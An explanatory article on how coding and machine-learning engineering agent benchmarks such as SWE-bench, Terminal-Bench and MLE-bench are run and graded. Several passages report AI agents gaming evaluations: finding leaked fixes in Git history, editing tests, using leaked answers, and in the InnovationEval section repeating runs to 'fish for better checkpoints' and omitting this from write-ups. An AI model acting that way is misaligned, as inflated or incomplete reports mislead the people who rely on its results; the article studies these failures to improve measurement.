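# How coding and machine-learning engineering agents are benchmarked

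## What an agent benchmark score is a score of

An agent benchmark tests how well an AI system carries out work on a computer. The system receives a task, such as a bug to fix or a predictive model to train, and works on it alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands and change files without affecting anything outside. When the system stops or runs out of time, a grading program checks the result. The score is the share of tasks the system passes.

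Company announcements tend to print an agent's benchmark score beside the name of a language model, but the score also depends on the software around the model, the choice of tasks, the machine, the grading program and luck. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may differ in any of these.

### Questions and tasks

In most earlier tests of language models, the model read a prompt and wrote one response, which a grader marked right or wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls this single-turn evaluation. HumanEval, an early coding test, has this form. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) notes that most HumanEval problems can be solved in a few lines of code.

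In an agent benchmark, the system acts, reads the result and acts again, for minutes or hours. It might list a folder, open a file, run a program, read the error message and edit a line. Each step can change the environment for the next, so an early mistake can spoil later work. The material is also far too large to fit in a prompt. The codebases that Jimenez and colleagues collected average 438,000 lines, of which the human programmer's fix changes about 33.

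The grade depends almost entirely on the end state. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked the flight but is graded on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a coding agent gets no credit for saying it has fixed the bug.

A benchmark can use tasks from real software without testing an agent. In the first SWE-bench experiments, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model read them and wrote its whole change in one response, without running any code. Jimenez and colleagues reported that Claude 2, the best model of the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. Later users of the same tasks let the system explore the code and test its own changes, which is now the normal way to run them.

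### One bug, ten attempts

Suppose a Python library parses dates, and a user complains that it rejects 29 February 2024. A benchmark builder can turn the complaint into a task. The system under test gets the complaint and a copy of the library from before the repair, but not the two tests that decide the result. One test checks that the library accepts 29 February 2024, and the other checks that it still rejects 29 February 2023, which is not a real date.

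The *model* is the language model, which produces text and tool calls (requests to run a command or edit a file) but cannot carry out those calls itself. The *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies the prompts and tools, executes the calls, passes the results back, manages how much of the history the model can see, and has a rule for stopping. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds. An *agent* is one or more models together with one scaffold. The *evaluation harness* is separate from the agent. It prepares the sandbox with the date library in it, starts the agent, and runs the hidden tests at the end.

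A *trial* is one attempt by one agent at one task. Suppose that in the first trial the agent finds the line that gives February 28 days, changes the number to 29, sees that the 2024 date now works, and stops. The change fails the hidden tests because the library now accepts the 2023 date too. In the second trial, the agent writes a proper leap-year rule and passes. The *trajectory* of a trial is the full record of model calls, tool calls and what they returned, and a reader could use it to find where the first trial went wrong.

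If the agent passes in seven trials out of ten, its *pass rate* on this task is 70%. Across a whole benchmark, the pass rate is the share of tasks, or of trials, that the grader accepted. A task that the grader accepted counts as *resolved*, but Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) point out in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* that this does not establish that the project's maintainers would take the change.

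"Harness" can mean either the software around the model, also called the scaffold, or the infrastructure that runs and grades the evaluation. Many sources use it in the first sense, so a "harness comparison" is often a comparison of Claude Code with Codex. Anthropic distinguishes the two as "agent harness (or scaffold)" and "evaluation harness". Shayanfar and colleagues use "scaffold" for the first and "harness" only for the second, which is less ambiguous.

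### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Each task pairs a reported problem with the change that fixed it, and solutions are graded with the repository's own tests. Because the full set is costly to run, its makers also offer SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a second subset, made to screen out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. For this subset, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, and the final set has 500.

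SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a separate collection of larger tasks. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Some of the tasks come from the private code of start-up companies, and only 731 of the 1,865 tasks are public.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the leading test of machine-learning engineering, is built from competitions on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. It recreates 75 past competitions so that an agent can enter them offline, with up to 24 hours for each. The headline figure is the *medal rate*, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a Kaggle bronze medal.

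Terminal-Bench covers anything a person might do by typing commands. Its first release included building the Linux kernel from source and fitting peaks in a light spectrum. It has since changed more than the others. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, and a sixth followed that November.

| Benchmark | Date | Type of task | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
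| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Settle a reported issue in a Python repository | 2,294 | The repository's tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | The same, after screening by developers | 500 | The repository's tests |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | Train a model for a past Kaggle competition | 75 | The competition's metric, set against the human leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025; version 4.0 in August 2026 | Varied work at a command line | 80 at first; 66 in version 4.0 | Tests on the end state |
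| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Make a larger change, often across several files and in several languages | 1,865 (731 public) | Repository tests, after human review |

### Six inputs

Six things produce a score on any of these benchmarks, and each can move the number while the other five stay put.

1. The model: with one scaffold and the same 731 tasks, Deng and colleagues measured 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.
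2. The scaffold: GPT-4's published scores on SWE-bench Lite ran from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it, OpenAI noted in 2024.
3. The task set: the model Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a drop of 50 percentage points (the unit for a difference between two percentages).
4. The machine and the time limit: GPT-4o's medal rate on MLE-bench rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues allowed it 100 hours per competition in place of 24.
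5. The grader: without the hidden test for 29 February 2023, the crude repair to the date library would have passed.
6. Chance: over three *seeds*, or complete repetitions of the evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's medal rate in the same study averaged 7.6% with a standard error of 1.8 points, so three more could easily have averaged 6% or 9%.

The third and fourth items often change together, and a reader who knows only the benchmark's name may not notice. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks from version 3.0, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Its maintainers now number versions by how a change affects old results. If the tasks or the machine change, the first digit goes up and agents must run again. If only the grader changes, the second digit goes up and the maintainers can regrade the saved output of old trials.

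### What is in use in late 2026

The oldest software benchmarks have lost much of their credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, which it had helped to make, because many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests and there was evidence of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the top score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI judged that about three in ten tasks there were defective too.

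For a picture of current practice, the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems independently of their makers, is a fair example. Version 2.1, dating from November 2026, is the plain average of three benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* sets out:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 unpublished tasks from the company Cognition. Agents change real open-source code, and the grading rubric aims to capture whether a maintainer would merge the result.
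- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the 66 tasks of version 4.0 with revised graders.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 tasks from Scale AI. Agents trace how a repository's code behaves and answer a question about it, and a language model marks the answer against a list of criteria.

Each agent attempts each of the 322 tasks three times, for a total of 966 trials. The three benchmarks count equally despite their different sizes, so one Terminal-Bench task weighs twice as much as one FrontierCode task. An agent that goes from always failing a Terminal-Bench task to always passing it gains half a point on the index. The index is not strictly a pass rate, because a FrontierCode attempt that clears every essential check scores between 70% and 100%, depending on lesser checks. An attempt that fails an essential check scores zero. On all three benchmarks, an attempt that runs out of time also scores zero. On the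 first two, a pass scores zero if reviewers trace it to cheating, such as copying a published solution.

The index lists agents, with a separate row for each setting that changes behaviour, such as how much reasoning the model does. A row that names one model may include another model's work, because some agents hand a task to a different model when the first declines it on safety grounds. Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other.

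The index began in May 2026 and was on its eighth version by November. A selection from SWE-bench Pro was one of the first three components and lasted about a month. DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, replaced it and was later replaced by FrontierCode. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.1, and scoring for the question-answering component changed so that an answer must now meet every criterion to earn any credit. Index scores from May and November therefore come from different tests. MLE-bench has never been part of the index, although Terminal-Bench includes some machine-learning work.

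### Who relies on the scores

AI developers use agent benchmark scores in decisions about release and safety. In 2024 OpenAI included SWE-bench Verified in the evaluations for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, as one sign of whether a model could act autonomously. Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench for the same purpose and suggested it could also be used under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. In these decisions, the more serious error is a score that is too low. A model that looks weak in a poor scaffold may do much better once somebody builds a better one, and OpenAI concluded that risk assessments have to allow for such improvements.

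A software team choosing a product wants to know how it will do on the team's own work, and a benchmark's label is a poor guide to that. Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three measures: how widely the reference change spreads across the code, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central and complex the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures, even when both benchmarks consisted of bug fixes. Cost also matters to buyers, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists cost and running time per task next to the scores.

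Researchers who compare models over time handle the scaffold in different ways. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs every model in the same bare command-line scaffold, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The SWE-bench website does the same in its default view of Verified. The research group Epoch AI instead reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and scaffold, and its leaderboard keeps the best pairing for each model. A common scaffold makes the models easier to compare, but it may suit some of them badly. Using each model's best pairing reduces that disadvantage, but part of any gap between two models may then come from their scaffolds.

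## How a software engineering benchmark is run

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench both run the agent in a container, a sandbox that starts from a saved image of files and programs, so that every trial begins in the same state. SWE-bench's evaluation harness applies the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the code, while Terminal-Bench runs a script that checks the work in the agent's own container. This difference affects what kinds of work each benchmark can test and how a trial can fail even when the agent has done the job well.

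### A SWE-bench task, step by step

The reported problem behind a SWE-bench task is a GitHub *issue*, and the repair comes from a *pull request*, a bundle of changes that the maintainers merged into the project. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each pull request contains tests as well as the repair, and OpenAI describes two groups of tests that grade an agent's work:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the repair is in. They check that the issue is settled.
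- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the repair. They check that the change has not broken anything else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function gets no credit for the task.

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS` turns text into a formula. A user reported that it crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. A trial on this task runs as follows.

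1. The evaluation harness starts a container with SymPy and the software it depends on, and resets the code to the *base commit*, the saved version from before the repair.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and access to the code, but not the merged repair or the tests that came with it. It can reproduce the crash by running the example in the issue, then look for the faulty variable and try out a change.
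3. When the agent stops, a program compares the files with the base commit and writes the differences to a *patch*, a text that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The patch goes into a file with the task's identifier and the model's name.
4. The harness prepares the original code again, applies the patch and runs the two groups of tests. The merged pull request had added a line to SymPy's test for `kernS`, which checks that the text from the issue becomes the formula 2x/(x−1).

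If the agent had stopped the crash by making `kernS` return nothing for awkward input, the error in the issue would be gone, but the added test line would still fail. If the agent had produced the right formula but broken another function that SymPy already tests, the task would fail on the second group of tests.

The reviewers who screened this task found no fault in its description or test, but that is not true of every SWE-bench task. OpenAI recalled in 2026 that in the benchmark's early days, a different operating system or version of Python could also make tests fail, regardless of what the agent had written. In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers built a new evaluation harness that runs in Docker, the most common container software, largely to make results more reliable.

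Resetting the code does not always hide the answer, because Git, the program that records a repository's history, can keep later versions in the same folder. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the merged repairs still in the containers of SWE-bench Multilingual, a collection of 300 tasks in languages other than Python, where an agent could find them with an ordinary Git command. The team deleted the later history and retested eight models. None scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Each model ran only once per condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance alone would rarely leave all eight models level or lower.

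### Handing over the patch

SWE-bench's harness uses only the agent's patch, not its closing message or any other output. Scaffolds built for the benchmark, such as SWE-agent, routinely produce a patch. OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that people also use for office work and web browsing, does not, so it needs an *adapter*, software that connects it to the benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues compared two adapters on 350 tasks in eight programming languages, running OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 in both cases. The bare adapter put OpenClaw in the container, sent it the issue and asked the model to write a patch in its final message. The full adapter instructed the agent to edit the files, then generated the patch from those edits. The agent resolved 67 tasks (19.1%) with the bare adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full adapter.

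A patch typed by hand can fail because of an incorrect header, even when the code is right. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, is to stop a login function from querying the database when there is no username. The merged repair adds two lines, and its patch has the header `@@ -39,6 +39,8 @@`, meaning that a block starting at line 39 grows from six lines to eight. When OpenAI was checking for contamination, GPT-5.2 reproduced this repair from memory and got both new lines right, but its header placed the block at line 1 and showed it growing by only one line. The model had presented the patch as an approximation, but as a submission it would have failed before any test ran.

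The bare adapter failed mostly because 69.1% of its patches would not apply to the code. About 108 patches did apply, and 67 of those (62%) resolved their tasks, a rate much closer to the full adapter's score. The comparison is rough because the patches that applied may have been for easier tasks.

The full adapter also prepared the workspace more carefully, gave the agent a more detailed prompt and removed stray files from the patch. Zheng and colleagues tested these changes together, so the 54-point gap can't be attributed to patch extraction alone. A later version of the paper found a similar gap, with averages over three runs of 71.2% for the full adapter and 19.3% for the other. Fewer than 1.5% of the full adapter's patches failed to apply. A reader who saw only the lower score could have concluded that this model and scaffold could barely repair software.

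### Filtering the patch

A patch that applies may still contain changes that do not belong in it. Agents leave behind session records, caches and scripts they wrote to reproduce a bug, and a simple comparison with the base commit includes all of these. Agents can also edit the repository's tests, which could let a faulty fix pass.

Evaluators handle unwanted file changes in different ways. Zheng and colleagues ask the agent in the prompt not to change test files, and their software removes known stray files afterwards. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026), which graded 1,800 trials on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, filters more heavily, removing edits to tests, documentation, temporary scripts and some configuration files before grading.

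Filtering more files out of an agent's patch gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the grading, but it can also remove part of a legitimate fix. If the fix depends on a change to an excluded configuration file, the tests run without that change. Teams that use different filters can therefore run the same tests on different patches, even when their agents made identical edits.

### Terminal-Bench and Harbor

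A patch records only changes to the repository's files. If an agent fixes a bug by installing a newer version of a library, the program works in the agent's container, but the tests fail because the harness applies the patch in a container that still has the old version. Much of the work people do at a command line also produces results that a patch doesn't record, such as an installed program or a running service.

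Terminal-Bench grades the state of the container instead. Its team developed Harbor, an open-source framework for running such tasks. *Sandboxed agent evals with Harbor* (Altunyan, 2026) describes three parts of a Harbor task: a definition of the environment, an instruction for the agent, and a *verifier*, a script that inspects the container after the agent has stopped. A task can also include a reference solution, a script known to complete the task. The task's builder runs this script in place of an agent to check that the task can be solved and that the verifier accepts a correct result.

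In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent analyses a Raman spectrum of graphene, a record of scattered light whose peaks carry information about defects in the material. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, adapts the task for an imaginary physics laboratory. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes this version in detail. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and save the results in a file, which the verifier reads. A patch would not suit this task because there is no faulty code to repair.

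A verifier has to catch solutions that skip the required work. Before testing any models, the builders wrote a script that read off the height of each peak instead of fitting it. The script got the ratio that indicates defects right for all eight spectra in the set. A verifier that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the builders added checks on the fitted values of each peak.

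Harbor's documentation calls a collection of trials a *job*. A user starts one with a single command that names the benchmark and its version, the scaffold, the model and the number of trials to run at once. An example on Harbor's download page runs Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5, a hundred trials at a time, on rented cloud machines. Harbor collects the scores and trajectories, and it can run each task more than once. The Hugging Face example uses three trials per task, so a task the agent passes twice counts as two-thirds of a task in the agent's total.

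When a benchmark gets a new version, reruns and regrades are decided task by task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, Harbor compares the stored trials with the new version and reuses the results of every unchanged task.

The format suits many kinds of work. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks drawn from researchers' own workflows, in fields from biology to mathematics. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, resolves 30% of them. CompileBench tests whether agents can compile open-source programs. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* explains that the benchmark moved to Harbor because its own mix of scripts had become a burden. Harbor had 54 benchmarks to draw on by the time of Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a selection of hard tasks from many sources. SWE-bench also runs in Harbor, since a verifier can run a repository's tests as easily as it can check a file.

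When a benchmark grades work inside the agent's own container, everything the agent changed there remains, including any damage to programs the verifier needs. SWE-bench avoids this by carrying only the patch into a clean environment. Grading outside the agent's container gives other benchmarks similar protection, but someone must then decide which files to copy, and a missing file can also cause a good solution to fail.

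### What breaks in practice

Running these benchmarks takes a lot of infrastructure. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, November 2026) describes testing six open models on Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a benchmark from Google. In benchmarks of this kind, a task may contain a whole project with several applications running inside it, and the agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Grading can require another container and a language model as judge. Rogge writes that the work usually requires a workstation with Docker, several access keys for online services and a laptop that stays on for a day. Rogge's team ran everything on Hugging Face's servers instead.

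The run then no longer depends on a laptop, but it can still fail halfway through. harbor-hf, a tool for running Harbor benchmarks on the same servers, includes safeguards against problems during a run. It won't start unless the user has specified the exact version of the code, model, benchmark and container images, because an update on the second day could otherwise leave half of the trials running on different software. A separate watchdog program pauses the rented model servers if the program controlling them stops unexpectedly.

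Even when the benchmark's infrastructure works, a trial can end with nothing to grade. In the Hugging Face spectrum example, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 trials. PyTorchKR reports that 11 of them produced no results file and only two failed because the fit was wrong. This difference was visible only in the trajectories, because the score treats all 13 failures the same. A developer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's physics, even though most of the failures came from missing results files.

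### Counting crashed and empty runs

Zhao and colleagues count a missing or empty patch as a failure. This includes most refusals, because a model that declines a task normally leaves the files untouched. It therefore scores the same as a model that searched for the bug and never found it.

A trial that stops early may still have produced a useful patch. Zheng and colleagues collect the patch whether the agent finishes, runs out of time or crashes. If an agent repairs `kernS` in ten minutes and then keeps testing until the time limit, the task can still count as resolved. Under Artificial Analysis' rule for timeouts, the same work would receive no credit.

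Failures that have little to do with the agent, such as a container not starting or the company serving the model returning an empty response, are harder to classify. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough* (2026) tests how well agents use one of the company's software libraries. Its evaluation harness flags any run with no output, no tool calls and no answer, so that the run is not mistaken for an ordinary score of zero. Harbor's results table lists errors separately from the average score, as an example in *Kicking the Tyres on Harbor for Agent Evals* (2026) shows.

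How an evaluator handles crashed trials can change a score by several points. Suppose an agent passes 60 out of 100 trials, and ten of the others crash before the model does anything. Counting the crashes as failures gives a pass rate of 60%. Excluding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%. Rerunning them gives a rate between 60% and 70%. All three methods are defensible, but a reader needs to know which one the evaluator used.

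Excluding crashed runs is safest when crashes are random. If crashes mostly affect long or demanding tasks, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set, and an agent that crashes often may look better than it is. Hugging Face noticed the same effect in running times: a model that completed only the quick tasks appeared to be fast. Readers of its report can restrict a comparison to the tasks that all the models completed.

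## How a machine-learning engineering benchmark is run

A machine-learning benchmark has to measure how good the agent's result is, because a predictive model can nearly always be made a little more accurate, whereas a bug fix is finished once the tests pass. The benchmark also needs an outside standard for deciding whether the result is good enough. Training a model takes hours and usually requires a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. The same training code can also, by chance, produce a better model on one run than on the next. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) names this randomness as one of the difficulties specific to testing machine-learning agents.

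MLE-bench measures agents against human competitors, using a saved copy of each Kaggle competition's final leaderboard to work out where an agent would have finished.

### Turning an old competition into a task

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They excluded those run by users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. A competition had to require skills that engineers use today, have a clear description and use a metric that the team could compute itself. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each of the 75 competitions selected.

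The team also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimates were under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. The 22 easiest also form Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

Kaggle gives entrants a training set with the answers and a test set without them, and it often keeps the test answers secret even after the competition ends. When it does, MLE-bench makes a new test set from the public training data, usually using a tenth of it. For example, a competition on recognising dog breeds had 10,222 training photographs and 10,357 test photographs. The agent trains on about 9,200 of the training photographs, and the grader tests its model on the remaining 1,000 or so.

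The new test set is not always a tenth of the labelled data. For a competition on New York taxi fares, a tenth would have been more than a hundred times larger than Kaggle's original test set, so the builders held out 9,914 rides, the same number as Kaggle. A competition on kidney images had only eight labelled images, and the builders used three of them as the test set. To check that a new test set was about as hard as the original, they scored Kaggle's example submission on both and looked for similar results.

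### What the agent gets

The agent starts in a container that holds the competition's description, the data and some common Python packages. It has to train a model, run it on the test data and save the predictions as a CSV file (a plain-text table) in a set location. If the file is missing or saved somewhere else, the attempt fails.

MLE-bench provides a server that the agent can use as often as it likes, but only to check whether its submission file has the right format. Entrants in real Kaggle competitions can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. If the agent could get unlimited scores, it could adjust its predictions until they fitted the test set. Instead, it has to set aside part of its training data to estimate its own accuracy, as an engineer would on a new problem.

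The format check did not prevent badly formed submissions. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o with its best scaffold submitted a file in 70.7% of attempts, but only 54.9% of attempts produced a valid one. The prompt encouraged agents to use the server, but they didn't always do so.

Agents may not write predictions from their own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. A language model checks the logs for signs of either, and another program compares the agent's code with 50 public solutions to the same competition. If the similarity exceeds 60%, the attempt is disqualified pending review. Chan and colleagues ran both checks on the medal-winning submissions from 2024 and found no real violations, although the language model raised several false alarms.

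The recommended setup is:

- 24 hours per competition
- 36 virtual processors and 440 GB of memory
- one Nvidia A10 GPU, which has 24 GB of memory of its own
- at least three seeds, reported as a mean with its standard error

Developers may change the time and hardware settings if they disclose it, and leaderboard entries range from 12 to 36 hours per competition. Developers should also report the model, the scaffold, any internet access and any solutions included in the prompt. At the default settings, a run with one seed takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, so three seeds take up to 5,400.

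### From a score to a medal

The grader scores the predictions with the competition's metric. It then finds where that score would have placed on Kaggle's private leaderboard, which ranks entrants on data for which they couldn't see their scores during the competition. Chan and colleagues chose the private leaderboard over the public one because some entrants had tuned their models to the public scores.

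MLE-bench awards medals using Kaggle's cutoffs, which depend on how many teams took part in the competition. It applies them even to competitions that gave no medals at the time.

| Teams in the competition | Lowest place for gold | Lowest place for silver | Lowest place for bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | 10% of the way down | 20% of the way down | 40% of the way down |
| 100–249 | 10th | 20% of the way down | 40% of the way down |
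| 250–999 | 10th, plus 0.2% of the number of teams | 50th | 100th |
| 1,000 or more | 10th, plus 0.2% of the number of teams | 5% of the way down | 10% of the way down |

For example, an invented Kaggle competition involves detecting disease in photographs of leaves. Kaggle released 20,000 labelled photographs, and the benchmark's builders held back 2,000 of them for testing. The agent trains on the other 18,000 and submits a file with 2,000 rows, each giving the probability that the leaf in one test photograph is diseased.

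The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a random diseased leaf as more likely to be diseased than a random healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose the agent scores 0.941 and the original competition had 1,500 teams. The cutoffs are 150th place for bronze, 75th for silver and 13th for gold (ten places plus 0.2% of 1,500, which is three). If the teams in those places scored 0.939, 0.948 and 0.962, the agent wins a bronze medal.

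Now suppose the second seed scores 0.937, which earns no medal, and the third crashes. The agent has one medal from three attempts. Across 75 competitions and three seeds there are 225 attempts, so this medal adds 0.44 percentage points to the medal rate. A gold medal would have added the same amount. The second and third attempts add nothing. Developers can also report raw scores, but these are hard to average because each competition has its own metric.

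### Why the human comparison is imperfect

The cutoffs give medals to between 10% and 40% of teams, depending on the size of the competition, so teams picked at random from the leaderboards would have a medal rate in that range. A medal rate is therefore not a direct comparison with a typical human. A rate of 100% would be extraordinary, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different competitions by October 2024.

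The agents and the human entrants also worked under different conditions. The humans often had weeks or months, and could use the public leaderboard to see which ideas helped. The agents had a day and saw no scores, but could use methods that did not exist when the competitions were held. One competition, on identifying right whale calls, dates from 2013.

The new test sets also introduce some error. In at least three competitions, the top score is barely better than the median, so a small difference between the old and new test data could move an agent past hundreds of teams. In the kidney competition, the result depends on three images.

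Contamination is another worry, because many winning solutions are public. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% with the originals. That is decent evidence against simple memorisation by GPT-4o, but it doesn't cover later models. The medal rate is more useful for comparing agents run under the same conditions than for comparing agents with people.

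### Results from 2024 to 2026

The best agent in the original experiments was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. More than half of those medals were gold, about seven per seed, and Kaggle requires five golds for its Grandmaster title. But the agent beat the median human team in only 29.4% of attempts. It tended to do either very well or poorly, which fits Chan and colleagues' observation that agents did well when a familiar approach worked but had trouble recovering from mistakes. Newer tools may also have made some of the old competitions easy.

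Scores rose quickly after that. The best score on the public leaderboard was 31.6% in May 2025 and 61.3% in January 2026. Disarray, an agent that combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set the latest record of 77.8% in February 2026. It won medals in 90.9% of attempts at the easiest competitions and 71.1% at the hardest.

Disarray's developers acknowledge that it used leaked test answers, so 77.8% overstates what it can do by modelling alone. The highest rate without such an acknowledgement is 61.3%, achieved by two agents, one given 12 hours per competition and the other 24. All these entries predate the models released later in 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much better those models would do.

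The maintainers plan to repair several faulty competitions in version 2, which they still describe as upcoming. They have put off the repairs because changing the tasks now would make new results impossible to compare with old ones.

Even with its flaws fixed, MLE-bench would cover only part of machine-learning work. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a metric, while in AI research, researchers often have to find these themselves. Other benchmarks have tried to resemble research more closely, and they use different ways to judge results.

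### Human experts with the same time limit

RE-Bench, from the research non-profit METR, compares agents with new attempts by human experts instead of with the old leaderboard. The experts and agents work on the same open-ended research engineering tasks for the same length of time. The score measures how much they improve on the solution provided with each task, and zero means no improvement.

Every agent METR tested did better than the human experts when each had two hours, but with eight hours the humans overtook the best agents. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as people, and a few were very good. METR also examined larger total budgets by taking the best result from several experts who worked independently, and human scores kept rising as the total budget grew.

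These results come from models of the o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation, so they are weak evidence about present agents. They still show why a human baseline needs a stated time limit, because agents had already passed the experts if judged only by the two-hour results. METR (2026) found that most tests of AI research and development had no human baseline, or gave one only at eight or 40 hours.

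A newer comparison favours the agents. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended tasks and measured how much computing a participant needed to reach a given score. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. This was meant to separate judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time.

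If a model matches the best expert with half the compute for experiments, its *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, but all of it is above 1, the human baseline. The problems were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show how well a model chooses what to investigate.

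### Replicating published research

Agents can also be measured against published experiments. In PaperBench, agents replicate 20 AI papers, and their work is graded with a rubric, a list of what a good replication should contain. A rubric can give partial credit, which is useful when an agent gets most of the method right but doesn't finish the last experiment. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies PaperBench as a test of replication that doesn't require a new method.

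Grades can be unreliable when a language model decides whether each item on a rubric has been met. *ResearchGym* (2026) avoids this problem by running the evaluation scripts that came with each paper. It gives the agent the paper's data and the older methods used for comparison, but withholds the paper's main idea. The older methods' results serve as a lower bound and the paper's own result as a rough upper bound, which an agent may exceed because it doesn't have to find the same idea.

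### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI used a similar design on a larger scale in InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can come up with a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It belongs to *post-training*, the stage that turns a *base model*, trained mainly to continue text, into a useful assistant.

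GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on. The grade was the agent's improvement over the existing method as a percentage of SDPO's improvement over it. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get a grade of 15%.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

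Both agents reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People had to work out which part of the improvement was real, whereas on a Kaggle-style task a grader can check predictions against hidden answers and ignore the agent's claims.

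GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by reimplementing part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. These results cover only one paper, which can't be used to test invention in models that have trained on it.

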